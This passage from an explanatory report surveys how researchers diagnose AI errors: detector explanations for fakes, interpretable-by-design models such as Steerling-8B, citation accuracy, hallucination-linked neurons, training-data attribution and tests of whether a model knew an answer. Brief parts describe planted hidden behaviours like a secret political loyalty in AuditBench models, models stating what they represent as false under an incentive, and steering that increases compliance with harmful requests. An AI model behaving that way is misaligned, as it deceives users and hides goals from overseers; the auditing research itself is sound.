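| InternVL-3.5-14B | 83.7% | 42.3% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.3% | 71.8% | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The trained models did extremely well on generators they had seen and badly on new ones. Their explanations remained fluent, so a reader who judged them by style would hardly notice the difference. LLaVA's score for general similarity to the reference text fell only from 0.70 to 0.64, while its EvidenceScore dropped by almost half.

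The absolute scores are less bad than they appear, because people also disagree about how to explain a fake. When five annotators explained the same ten fakes, their EvidenceScore against each other was 0.44, not far above the trained models' scores on familiar generators.

A high EvidenceScore would still not show that the explanation was faithful to the detector, because the score only compares the explanation with a reference text describing what the editing model changed. A detector could base its verdict on a generator's faint statistical trace and then correctly describe a crooked shadow that played no part in that verdict. The collapse on new generators suggests that something like this happens. Shadows and misplaced objects can reveal fakes from any generator, so a verdict based on them should have held up better. Narang and colleagues likewise conclude that the trained models pick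 up traces specific to each generator.

XPlainVerse has the original of every fake, so researchers could directly test whether an explanation identifies the evidence a detector used. If the explanation cites a shadow, they could paste the original shadow back into the fake and run the detector again. If the detector still classifies the picture as fake with the same confidence, the shadow probably wasn't its main evidence. Pasting can leave its own traces, so they would need a control, such as pasting back a part the explanation didn't mention.

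## The view that explanations should be built in

If a detector bases its verdict on a faint statistical trace but cites a crooked shadow as the reason, its explanation does not describe how it reached that verdict. Some researchers conclude that developers should design models that produce a correct explanation along with each output, instead of adding explanations to finished models.

### Rudin's argument

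The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user can't tell which.

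An imitation can also give the right results for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so COMPAS may have used only those. She would replace COMPAS with a model simple enough to read. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs.

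Only part of Rudin's argument applies to generative models. LIME is the kind of imitation that Rudin criticises. So is the transcoder behind Claude's attribution graphs, which is why Lindsey and colleagues tested their findings in the real model. But an investigator who removes a web page from the prompt and runs the chatbot again is testing the chatbot itself. The result can be true of one answer without describing everything the model does.

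Rudin's remedy applies less well to generative models. Her claim that simple models match complex ones is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and numbers of arrests, and a short list of rules cannot write biographies or draw faces. But she argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Designers of generative models have taken this more modest approach, making one part of the network readable and leaving the rest opaque.

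### Image generators with named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer whose units stand for concepts that people have named. In a bird classifier, this layer might estimate wing colour and beak shape, and the rest of the network would predict the species from those estimates. A person could then see which estimate led to a wrong species and correct it. A few dozen concepts can't determine a whole picture, so concept-bottleneck generative models also pass along some numbers that don't stand for named concepts.

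Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, add such a layer to a finished image generator. They split the generator into two halves, leave both unchanged, and insert an encoder and a decoder between them. The encoder turns the first half's output into scores for concepts such as "smiling" plus 40 unnamed numbers, and the decoder turns the scores and numbers back into input for the second half.

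The training has three aims. Pictures made with the layer should match those made without it. The concept scores should match the labels that a separate classifier gives the pictures. Editing the scores should also change the picture to match, so if the researchers swap the scores for "smiling" and "not smiling", the classifier should detect the new expression.

In the main comparison, 47% of edits succeeded, compared with 26% for an earlier design that required training the whole generator. For a diffusion model, training took 29.5 chip-hours instead of 240. Image quality was slightly worse. A simpler version, which reads the concepts but isn't part of the generator, succeeded in 51% of edits. Successful editing is therefore weak evidence that a concept layer explains how the generator made a picture.

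For diagnosis, the choice of concepts matters most. If a layer's named concepts cover only smiles and hair colour, an error such as a sixth finger would have to be encoded in the unnamed numbers.

### Steerling-8B

In February 2026 Guide Labs announced *Steerling-8B* (2026), a language model it called the first interpretable model that could trace any token to its input, to concepts and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model has 8 billion parameters and generates text by diffusion, starting with a block of 64 masked tokens and filling them in over many rounds.

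A transformer does most of the computation. Just before the step that turns its final activations into scores for tokens, a concept module splits those activations, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

- k is a sum of named concepts, each weighted by how active it is.
- u is a similar sum of unnamed concepts that the model learned in training.
- ε is whatever the other two leave out.

The final step is linear, so the score for any token y splits exactly the same way:

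score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the list of weights for that token. To get the named concepts, the researchers had a language model tag passages of text, grouped nearly 14 million different tags, and had a language model name the groups. After they merged near-duplicates, 33,732 concepts remained. There are about three times as many unnamed ones. For each token, the module uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

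Suppose Steerling gave Hendrika Valkenaar's birthplace as Amsterdam with a probability of 22%, and the true answer, Deventer, had 2%. The difference between their scores is ln(22/2), or about 2.4. The module might attribute 0.9 of this to named concepts, 1.2 to unnamed ones and 0.3 to the remainder. An investigator could see how much a concept such as "large European cities" favoured Amsterdam. A concept such as "Dutch towns" might raise both scores equally, so it would not explain the choice between them.

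Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module accounts for 89% of the size of the scores in the finished chat model, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. In the Valkenaar example, the same calculation gives 88%, although the named concepts contribute only 38%.

The module also comes at the end of the network, so it could show that "large European cities" was active, but not why it was active or why the transformer failed to retrieve Deventer. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't made the whole model understandable.

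Steerling has an advantage for measuring the prompt's influence. Methods such as SHAP remove words, which can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Steerling's training included masked tokens throughout, so an investigator can mask a word and still have an input that resembles the training data.

The link to training data is much weaker than the announcement suggests. The software searches about 11 billion passages for those most similar to the output, and Madsen and colleagues state that this doesn't show those passages caused the output. Guide Labs also omitted direct support for this search from its public software package.

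### Whether the concepts mean what their names say

To test the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people lists of words that were unusually common in passages tagged with a concept. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that they did not in 17%, and the rest were borderline. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the AI-written names 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people 3.50. Names of similar but wrong concepts got 2.72 or less. These results are good evidence that the names suit the training text, but they don't test what the concepts do in the trained model.

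Injecting a concept into the model is a more direct test. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers injected them. They then continued training the model, partly on responding to injected concepts, and the average presence of the intended concept in the generated text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2.

A concept can also carry hidden information, which researchers call leakage. For example, a "sports" concept might also encode gender. The sum would still correctly predict the immediate effect of weakening that concept, but the concept's name would mislead the investigator. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) separates the labelled concepts in an input from "nuisances", the unlabelled factors that also shape it. Training a unit to recognise sport doesn't by itself stop it from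 encoding nuisances too.

Steerling's developers tried to limit leakage by giving the final step the correct concept labels during part of the training. They had to phase the labels out because none exist when someone uses the model. They also penalised overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which discourages duplication but doesn't prevent the "sports" concept from encoding gender. Their measure of this overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during the final training for chat.

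A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this objection, because the active concepts contribute directly to every token's score. However, these concepts may only summarise a choice already made in earlier layers.

### Predictions tied to training examples

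Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, replace named concepts with prototypes, each of which represents a cluster of similar contexts in the training text. At each token, the model selects the few prototypes closest to its final activations. The score for token y is then

score(y) = r·W_y + Σ aᵢ (pᵢ·W_y)

where pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is its similarity to the activations (never negative), and r is the remainder. Training pulls each prototype towards activations from real text, and those activations towards their nearest prototype.

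For example, when a children's story about something broken stops at "can be fixed with a little", the model gives high probabilities to "help", "glue" and "love". An investigator can see which prototypes raised each word's score and read the training passages near those prototypes.

The models had between 130 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Their average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of matched ordinary models, and sometimes higher. The method traced outputs to training data about 500 times faster than standard gradient methods with the same memory. Speed doesn't show that the method finds the right examples, and a removal test like Sindlinger and colleagues' would be stronger evidence that it does. A prototype for birthplaces could also point to thousands of biographies without identifying the source of a particular false claim.

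### The cost in capability

Any loss of performance from Steerling's concept module is harder to measure. Before being trained for chat, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven tests, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. After that training, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with 45.4% for five such models. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the concept module may not be responsible for the gap.

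Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, over a roughly thousandfold range of computation. They found no sign that the module hurt performance more at larger scales. It makes up about 4% of the parameters at Steerling's size, and its share would be smaller in a larger model. These results are encouraging, but nobody has shown that the design works in a model as capable as today's leading chatbots.

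### Answers with citations

Developers can also keep an ordinary language model and control its sources. A search tool finds passages, the developers prompt the model to answer only from them, and the model cites a passage for each claim. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) describes three ways of producing citations: training the model to write them, adding them afterwards with a search tool or a checking model, and deriving them from the model's computations, as ContextCite does.

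Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and recall is the share of claims that the citations fully support. For example, if an answer contains four claims and five citations, and three of the citations support their claims, precision is 60%. If those three fully support only two of the claims, recall is 50%.

Citations in deployed systems often fail this test, as the New York Times study of Google's AI Overviews found. Oesterling and colleagues note that retrieval can make models more factual without ending hallucination. A model told to use only the supplied passages can still draw on what it learned in training, because the instruction is just more text in the prompt. A separate program can check each claim against its citation and delete unsupported claims, but it will also make some mistakes.

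Even a citation that supports a claim may not show why the model made that claim. A chatbot could give a registration deadline it learned in training, then link to a page that happens to agree. To test for that, an investigator has to remove the page and run the model again.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses interventions of this kind to train a model to end its answer with a line that lists the supplied information it relied on, or reads "none". The interventions determine which line is correct. Such a line could give an investigator a good lead, but it is generated text and can be false.

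In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to cite documents from memory, without a search tool. Their simplest method adds each document's title to the end of its text. A more thorough method also trains the model on generated questions and answers that link facts to titles and titles to facts. The table gives the citation precision of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with each method, and of GPT-4.1 without this training.

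| Source of the questions | Titles added | Titles and questions | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| New fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not reported |

The extra training helped a lot, but at least two thirds of the citations still failed. The measure is strict for scientific papers and fictional documents, because it accepts only one designated source. GPT-4.1 scored zeros partly because it could write any title, while the trained models had to choose from a list. Its answers about scientific papers still scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, which shows that a model can answer accurately without citing the right source.

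The fictional documents are the most informative for diagnosis. The model could hardly have learned their contents elsewhere, so a correct citation shows where the fact came from. For a fact repeated across the web, the cited page might be only one of many the model learned it from. When the researchers added a search tool, retrieved citations worked better than citations from memory if the search was good, but worse if it was poor.

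### Models that already exist

Most people use models without any of these designs. Kulkarni and colleagues' layer for image generators is one way to address this, and *Concept Layers* (2025) proposes adding concepts to existing language models without new learned parameters. Retrofitting may give worse explanations, though. Ley and colleagues could attach prototypes to a finished model, but the prototypes were clearest when they were trained together with the model from the start.

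A retrofit also can't recover the record of an earlier answer. Even if Anthropic added a concept layer to Claude, the wrong Michigan deadlines would still have come from the version without it. If the modified model no longer made the error, investigators would have to find out whether the new layer had changed its behaviour.

### What a built-in record would leave to diagnosis

For faults in the running system, an ordinary log might be more useful than a new kind of model. It would need to save the complete prompt, including hidden instructions and retrieved pages, as well as the model version, the token probabilities and the random numbers. With such a log, xAI could have seen at once that someone had changed Grok's instructions. Anthropic could have seen that faulty software was dropping the network's most probable token, if the log had saved the probabilities before the faulty step.

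A concept record would be narrower, showing only which named concepts raised the score of the false token. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using such a record to identify the concepts behind a harmful output and then suppress them. For Valkenaar, suppressing "large European cities" might stop the model from answering "Amsterdam", but the model still couldn't answer "Deventer" if it had never learned that answer.

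The investigator would still have to find out why the model lacked the fact, why it answered anyway, and which training data led it to prefer large cities. For a deepfake, a concept record might show that the system represented a politician and a bribe, but not who asked for the picture or why.

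## Whether different methods find the same cause

An investigator with full access to a model could use several methods to study why it gave a false birthplace for Hendrika Valkenaar, and could find several possible causes, such as a group of neurons, a few training documents or a sentence in the prompt. If the error has one definite cause, independent methods should agree on it, and removing it should change the output. Researchers have tested this mainly for neurons and training documents, and in both cases the methods agree less than hoped.

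### Neurons that predict false answers

In the Tsinghua University study *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict many of its false answers. They call these hallucination-associated neurons, or H-Neurons.

To find them, the researchers put each trivia question to a model ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, so that a single random draw would not decide the label. For each neuron they then calculated

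contribution = size of the neuron's output / size of its layer's whole output

and averaged this over the tokens of the answer itself. A classifier learned to predict false answers from these averages. Its training included an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and drives most of them to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which contribute more when the answer is false, are the H-Neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the classifier used about 35 of 348,160 neurons.

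On new trivia questions, the classifiers for six models were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. They also did better than random neurons on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, accuracy ranged from 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing, to 97%.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (that cats have feathers, for example), follow misleading text, drop a correct answer when challenged, and help with harmful requests. The researchers call this over-compliance and regard hallucination as one form of it, in which the model gives the user an answer even though it doesn't have one. The link is plausible, but these experiments don't show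 that switching the neurons off would correct a false answer, and the researchers say that simple suppression is not enough.

The H-Neurons paper also traces the neurons to pretraining. Classifiers trained on the finished chat models still beat chance when applied to the same models before chat training, and in most of the models, later training had changed the H-Neurons less than other neurons. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining produces the errors. But it only shows when the signal arose, and the signal might reflect something as simple as an unfamiliar name in the question.

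### Five checks on the selection

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the study on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection replicated, with AUROCs for Gemma of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions from web searches. The researchers then used five checks to test whether hallucination arises specifically in the selected neurons.

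| Check | Warning sign | Result for Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Look for similar neurons outside the selection | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 with one | 19 of 22 do |
| Repeat the selection on resampled data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Compare with a classifier that spreads its weights | Fewer than half of the neurons in common | 0% to 25% |
| Switch the neurons off, and do the same to random neurons in the same layers | No effect beyond that of the random neurons | Accuracy fell 2.4 points, against 1.4 for random neurons |
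| Compare selections across datasets and models | Almost no overlap | Trivia and biomedical selections share four neurons, and no neuron is in all three |

Overlap here means the number of neurons two selections share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two selections of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 have about six in common. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoffs are rules of thumb.

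Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% for Gemma on trivia, and from 48.6% to 47.7% for MedGemma on biomedical questions, although accuracy should have risen if these neurons caused false answers. Doubling the activations also lowered it slightly. Cavus and colleagues take the drop as support for a causal role, since it was statistically significant and random neurons did not reproduce it. However, they kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, while Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights, so their selection may include neurons that help produce correct answers. Cavus and colleagues also did not test whether changing the activations damaged the model's other abilities. Their experiment shows that the neurons have a small effect on answers, but it does not show that they cause false ones.

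### Why a sparse classifier picks one neuron of a pair

The selections are unstable because of how an L1 penalty treats neurons that carry the same information. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, and the classifier predicts best when their weights add up to 2. The L1 penalty is the same however that total is split between them, as long as neither weight is negative. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, changes with the split.

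| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three rows make identical predictions. The L2 penalty favours an even split, but the L1 penalty doesn't favour any of them. In real data A and B differ slightly, and the L1 classifier will usually give all the weight to whichever fits the sample a little better. Changing a few questions can reverse the choice, so whether the published list contains A or B would depend on which questions the researchers happened to use.

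This matters when an investigator tries to remove the cause. If the model uses both neurons, switching off A leaves B's contribution in place. If it uses only B, switching off A has no effect on the error, even though A predicts the error as well as B does.

Gemma's results are consistent with this. The neurons selected using web-search questions did not overlap with those selected using biomedical questions, yet the classifier trained on the web-search questions scored 0.81 on the biomedical ones. Different neurons evidently carry much of the same information.

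### Whether switching neurons off corrects errors

Two other studies from 2026 found that neurons can predict errors without controlling them. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five small models. The average AUROC was 0.78 on the kind of task used for training and 0.56 on the others. One classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, so the neurons associated with errors in code were associated with correct answers on moral questions. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons in three of the models, the error rate changed by only 0.19 percentage points, well within chance. Errors on some of the tasks, such as judging whether financial news is positive, are wrong labels rather than invented facts. This may be why the classifiers transferred worse than those of Cavus and colleagues, who used only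 factual questions.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested four models on medical questions. Their probes had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86, and 500 random neurons did almost as well as the best selection. In all 16 comparisons, changing the selected neurons corrected answers no better than changing random ones, though some comparisons had too few errors to detect a modest effect.

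Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many neurons. The detection scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the researchers pooled four sets of questions with very different error rates. A probe could score well partly by detecting which set a question came from, and many random groups of neurons would probably suffice for that. Meditron-7B's probe scored 0.80 on the pooled questions, but probes trained and tested on each of the two exam sets alone scored 0.61 and 0.58.

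The best counterexample is a study of fake references, *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026). It used a classifier that combines L1 and L2 penalties, which makes it less likely to pick arbitrarily between two similar neurons. The study repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons chosen more than 60% of the time, which left between 30 and 224 neurons for each part of a reference, such as the title or the authors.

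Switching off the title neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Making the title neurons four times stronger reduced correct titles to 4.7%, but it also ruined the rest of the reference, so part of that drop probably came from general damage.

These experiments used only about 100 references per condition, so the gain in title accuracy amounts to six or seven references. Switching off the neurons for years and venues made those details less accurate. The study shows that carefully selecting which neurons to switch off can sometimes improve answers, but the evidence for a distinct cause is weak.

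### Agreement between training data attribution methods

Methods that trace an output to training documents disagree even more. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them, using 35 fine-tuned models and 1,000 documents for each. The methods fall into four groups, which rely on gradients, the model's activations, a separate model's summary of each text's meaning, or shared words.

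The researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two randomly chosen documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same group. Between groups, it exceeded 65% only when comparing methods based on shared words with methods based on shared meaning. The rank correlation between gradient methods and methods based on meaning was negligible.

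Even within the gradient group, the rankings from an influence function and from a plain gradient comparison had almost no correlation on average, although each method predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Both results are possible because the pairwise test fits a separate rule for each output, and that rule can reverse the order. The two methods may therefore rank documents the same way for some outputs and the opposite way for others, so a document that supports a false answer according to one method could work against it according to the other.

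Schoenegger and Roth also read a sample of the top-ranked documents. Word matching often picked documents that shared a prompt template, while the gradient and meaning-based methods tended to find examples of a similar task. The study did not test which documents had affected the models, so it can show that the methods disagree but not which of them is correct.

### Errors in following a training run

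Some attribution methods do make measurable mistakes. Trajectory-based attribution follows the steps of training in order, whereas an influence function uses only the finished model. It estimates how the weights would have shifted if one step had left out a training example, then carries that shift forward to the end:

effect ≈ η × ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ × [ Π (I − ηₜHₜ) ] × ∇ℓ(example)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and H is the curvature of the loss. The product covers every later step. For a single weight with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the shift by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so about 11% of the shift remains after ten steps.

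This formula assumes training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest procedure. Most current models are trained with AdamW, which also adjusts the size of each weight's step using earlier gradients. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW and tests both versions by retraining models with an example left out of one step. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and real effects, where 1 is perfect agreement.

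| Model | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error comes from treating the effect of each change as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps left, so scores are least reliable for examples used early in a long training run.

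These results also limit what agreement can prove. Two methods that both assume SGD could give similar rankings because they share the same mistake.

### Three readings of disagreement

When two methods identify different causes, one method may be wrong. Deng and colleagues show that this happens, and retraining can reveal the error.

The cause may also be spread over many parts of the model. Each method could then find a different piece, and removing any one piece would do little. An investigator can test this by removing larger and larger groups of parts. If the cause is spread out, the effect should grow with the size of the group, and different groups of the same size should have similar effects. The model's other answers need to stay correct during the test, since removing enough parts will damage any model.

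The methods may also answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues distinguish between methods that describe what is associated with an output, methods that predict the effect of an intervention, and methods that estimate what would have happened with a different input. For instance, H-Neurons predict errors well, but this doesn't imply that changing them will correct an error.

Even two interventions can give different numbers that are both right. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a tool for finding the step where an AI agent went wrong. It includes a simulated task that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong again in 30% of reruns, so rerunning one step prevents the failure 70% of the time and rerunning both prevents it 91% of the time. The two separate effects add up to 140%, which is more than the combined effect of 91%. The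 Shapley value divides the 91% equally, giving each step 45.5%, and the tool's estimates were close, at 44% and 45%. The 70% figure is the one an engineer needs if only one step can be repaired, while the Shapley value suits someone who wants to divide responsibility between the steps.

### Tests with planted causes

The simulation had a built-in cause, so the methods' answers could be checked against it. Researchers have begun to do the same with language models. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They then changed one property of the training data at a time.

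With one document per fact, an attribution method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the made-up names were distinctive. Earlier benchmarks had differed in several of these properties at once, which helps explain why keyword search beat influence functions in some and lost in others.

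Yu and colleagues also found a reason for the failures. If the model gives a token the probability p, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log [p/(1 − p)])

The left side is the gradient that most methods use. When the model has learned a fact well and p is 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks this gradient to a hundredth of the one on the right. The token that states the fact then has little influence on the document's score, and averaging over the whole document reduces it further. Using the gradient on the right and keeping only each document's highest-scoring tokens added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of correct documents found. Much of the disagreement in this test therefore came from correctable errors in the methods.

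Researchers have also planted behaviours in models to test whether auditors can find them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. Auditors had more success with behaviours taught through invented documents than with those taught through examples of the behaviour. The way researchers plant a cause therefore affects how easily others find it, and a method that passes such a test may still fail on an error that arose naturally.

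A flawed test can also produce a poor score. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) guards against this by including sentences from which the researchers deleted the only positive or negative word. The researchers know which way each deletion should shift the model's judgment, so they can check that their procedure detects the shift.

None of these tests compares neuron selection, training data attribution and prompt deletion on the same false answer. Researchers could do this with three copies of a small model. They could train the first on 20 articles that place Valkenaar's birth in Utrecht, the second on no articles about her, and the third on her true birthplace, Deventer, and then give the third a prompt containing the false one. Training data attribution should find the 20 articles for the first copy, and prompt deletion should find the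 false line in the third copy's prompt. A method would be wrong if it confidently attributed the second copy's answer to a source document about her. If the same neurons were active in all three copies, their activity would be a sign of a false answer but would not reveal its source.

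## Whether the model knew the right answer

Suppose one copy of a model was trained on text giving Valkenaar's true birthplace, Deventer, and another was trained on nothing about her. If both answer "Utrecht", they need different repairs. More training text would do little for the first copy, which has already learned "Deventer", but the second can't give the right answer reliably until someone supplies it.

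Here, "knew" means that the weights hold information the model can use to produce or pick out the right answer under some stated conditions. Researchers disagree partly because they choose different conditions.

### Four cases

| What happened | Evidence that would identify it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | It fails even when it only has to complete the source text | Add training text or a search tool |
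| It learned the fact but did not retrieve it | It fails on the plain question, but completes the source text or answers correctly after reasoning at length | Allow more reasoning, or supply a reminder |
| It retrieved the fact, but the prompt or a stronger association overrode it | It answers the plain question correctly, and the error comes and goes with a particular line or cue | Remove the line or cue |
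| It represented its statement as false and made it anyway | It answers correctly until an instruction or incentive favours a falsehood, and its activations still mark the statement as false | Remove the instruction or incentive |

A model that learned a falsehood instead of the fact, like the copy trained on 20 articles about Utrecht, belongs in the first row. A signal of familiarity is not enough to place a model in the second row. In the Karpathy case, the "known answer" features were active even though the model could not name one of his papers.

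### Semantic entropy

If a model gives a different birthplace each time, it is probably guessing. But two answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing, so comparing the text exaggerates the variation. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure variation in meaning instead. They sample ten answers to a question and use a language model to group them. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy is then

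SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1. If a service doesn't reveal probabilities, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose five of ten answers name Amsterdam, three Rotterdam and two Utrecht. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

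The result also depends on the sampling settings. The invented probabilities for Valkenaar's birthplace have an entropy of about 2.8 nats as computed and 1.6 at a temperature of 0.5, although the model's knowledge is the same in both cases. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same temperature.

Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording. Some of its mistakes came from how it grouped answers by meaning. For example, it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers about when a television service launched.

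The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Ten answers of "Utrecht" get the same score of zero as ten answers of "Deventer". Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from the start, along with lies told for a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, recommend also checking the model's calibration, which can reveal that a model is overconfident in general but not which confident answer is false.

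High entropy doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the model, either. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar, incorrect one. It may have been guessing between the two, or it may have learned the answer and retrieved it only some of the time.

### Confident errors on familiar facts

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model could otherwise answer. They kept questions that the model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them in a slightly different setting. In one setting, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, two students take a hard test that they only need to pass. The study used three measures of certainty, including semantic entropy. Depending on the model and the measure, between 10% and 40% of the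 resulting errors had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

The same errors tended to recur in both settings, so they were not just noise. But the test setting presents Bob, the student who answers, as the weaker of the two, so the model may have been imitating a weak student, much as Claude did when playing a preschooler. This objection applies less to the child setting.

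Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used steering in a follow-up, *HACK*, to check whether the models had the knowledge. They reasoned that steering can bring out a right answer only if the weights contain it. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on questions that the model had answered correctly elsewhere, and less than 8% of the errors on other questions, which supports the way they sorted the errors. But most of the errors on known facts remained, so a model may have learned a fact even if steering fails to correct an error about it.

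These experiments used models with at most 27 billion parameters. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested commercial models on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. For instance, if the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", the answer is Enrico Fermi, not Albert Einstein. The researchers also asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. The table shows the results with little or no reasoning before the answer.

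| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when it had both facts | Wrong otherwise | Share of errors made with both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.0% | 78.1% |

Across all models and reasoning settings, 36% to 80% of the errors occurred although the model had answered both factual questions correctly. This share depends partly on how often the model had both facts. Gemini had them for 97% of the questions, so most of its errors would be on those questions even if the facts helped a great deal. The two middle columns better show whether the facts helped. Having both facts cut Gemini's error rate to about a ninth but made little difference to DeepSeek's, so missing facts explain few of DeepSeek's errors.

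Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, that override the deciding fact. However, when they put full profiles of both scientists in the prompt, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time. If associations override facts the model has already retrieved, they should often override the same facts in the prompt. The result therefore fits failed retrieval at least as well as it fits overriding, although text in the prompt may have more influence than a fact from the weights. The researchers describe their evidence as behavioural and did not examine activations in the commercial models.

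They also tried to detect the errors in a small Llama model. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.528, barely better than guessing.

### Probes for truth and hidden knowledge

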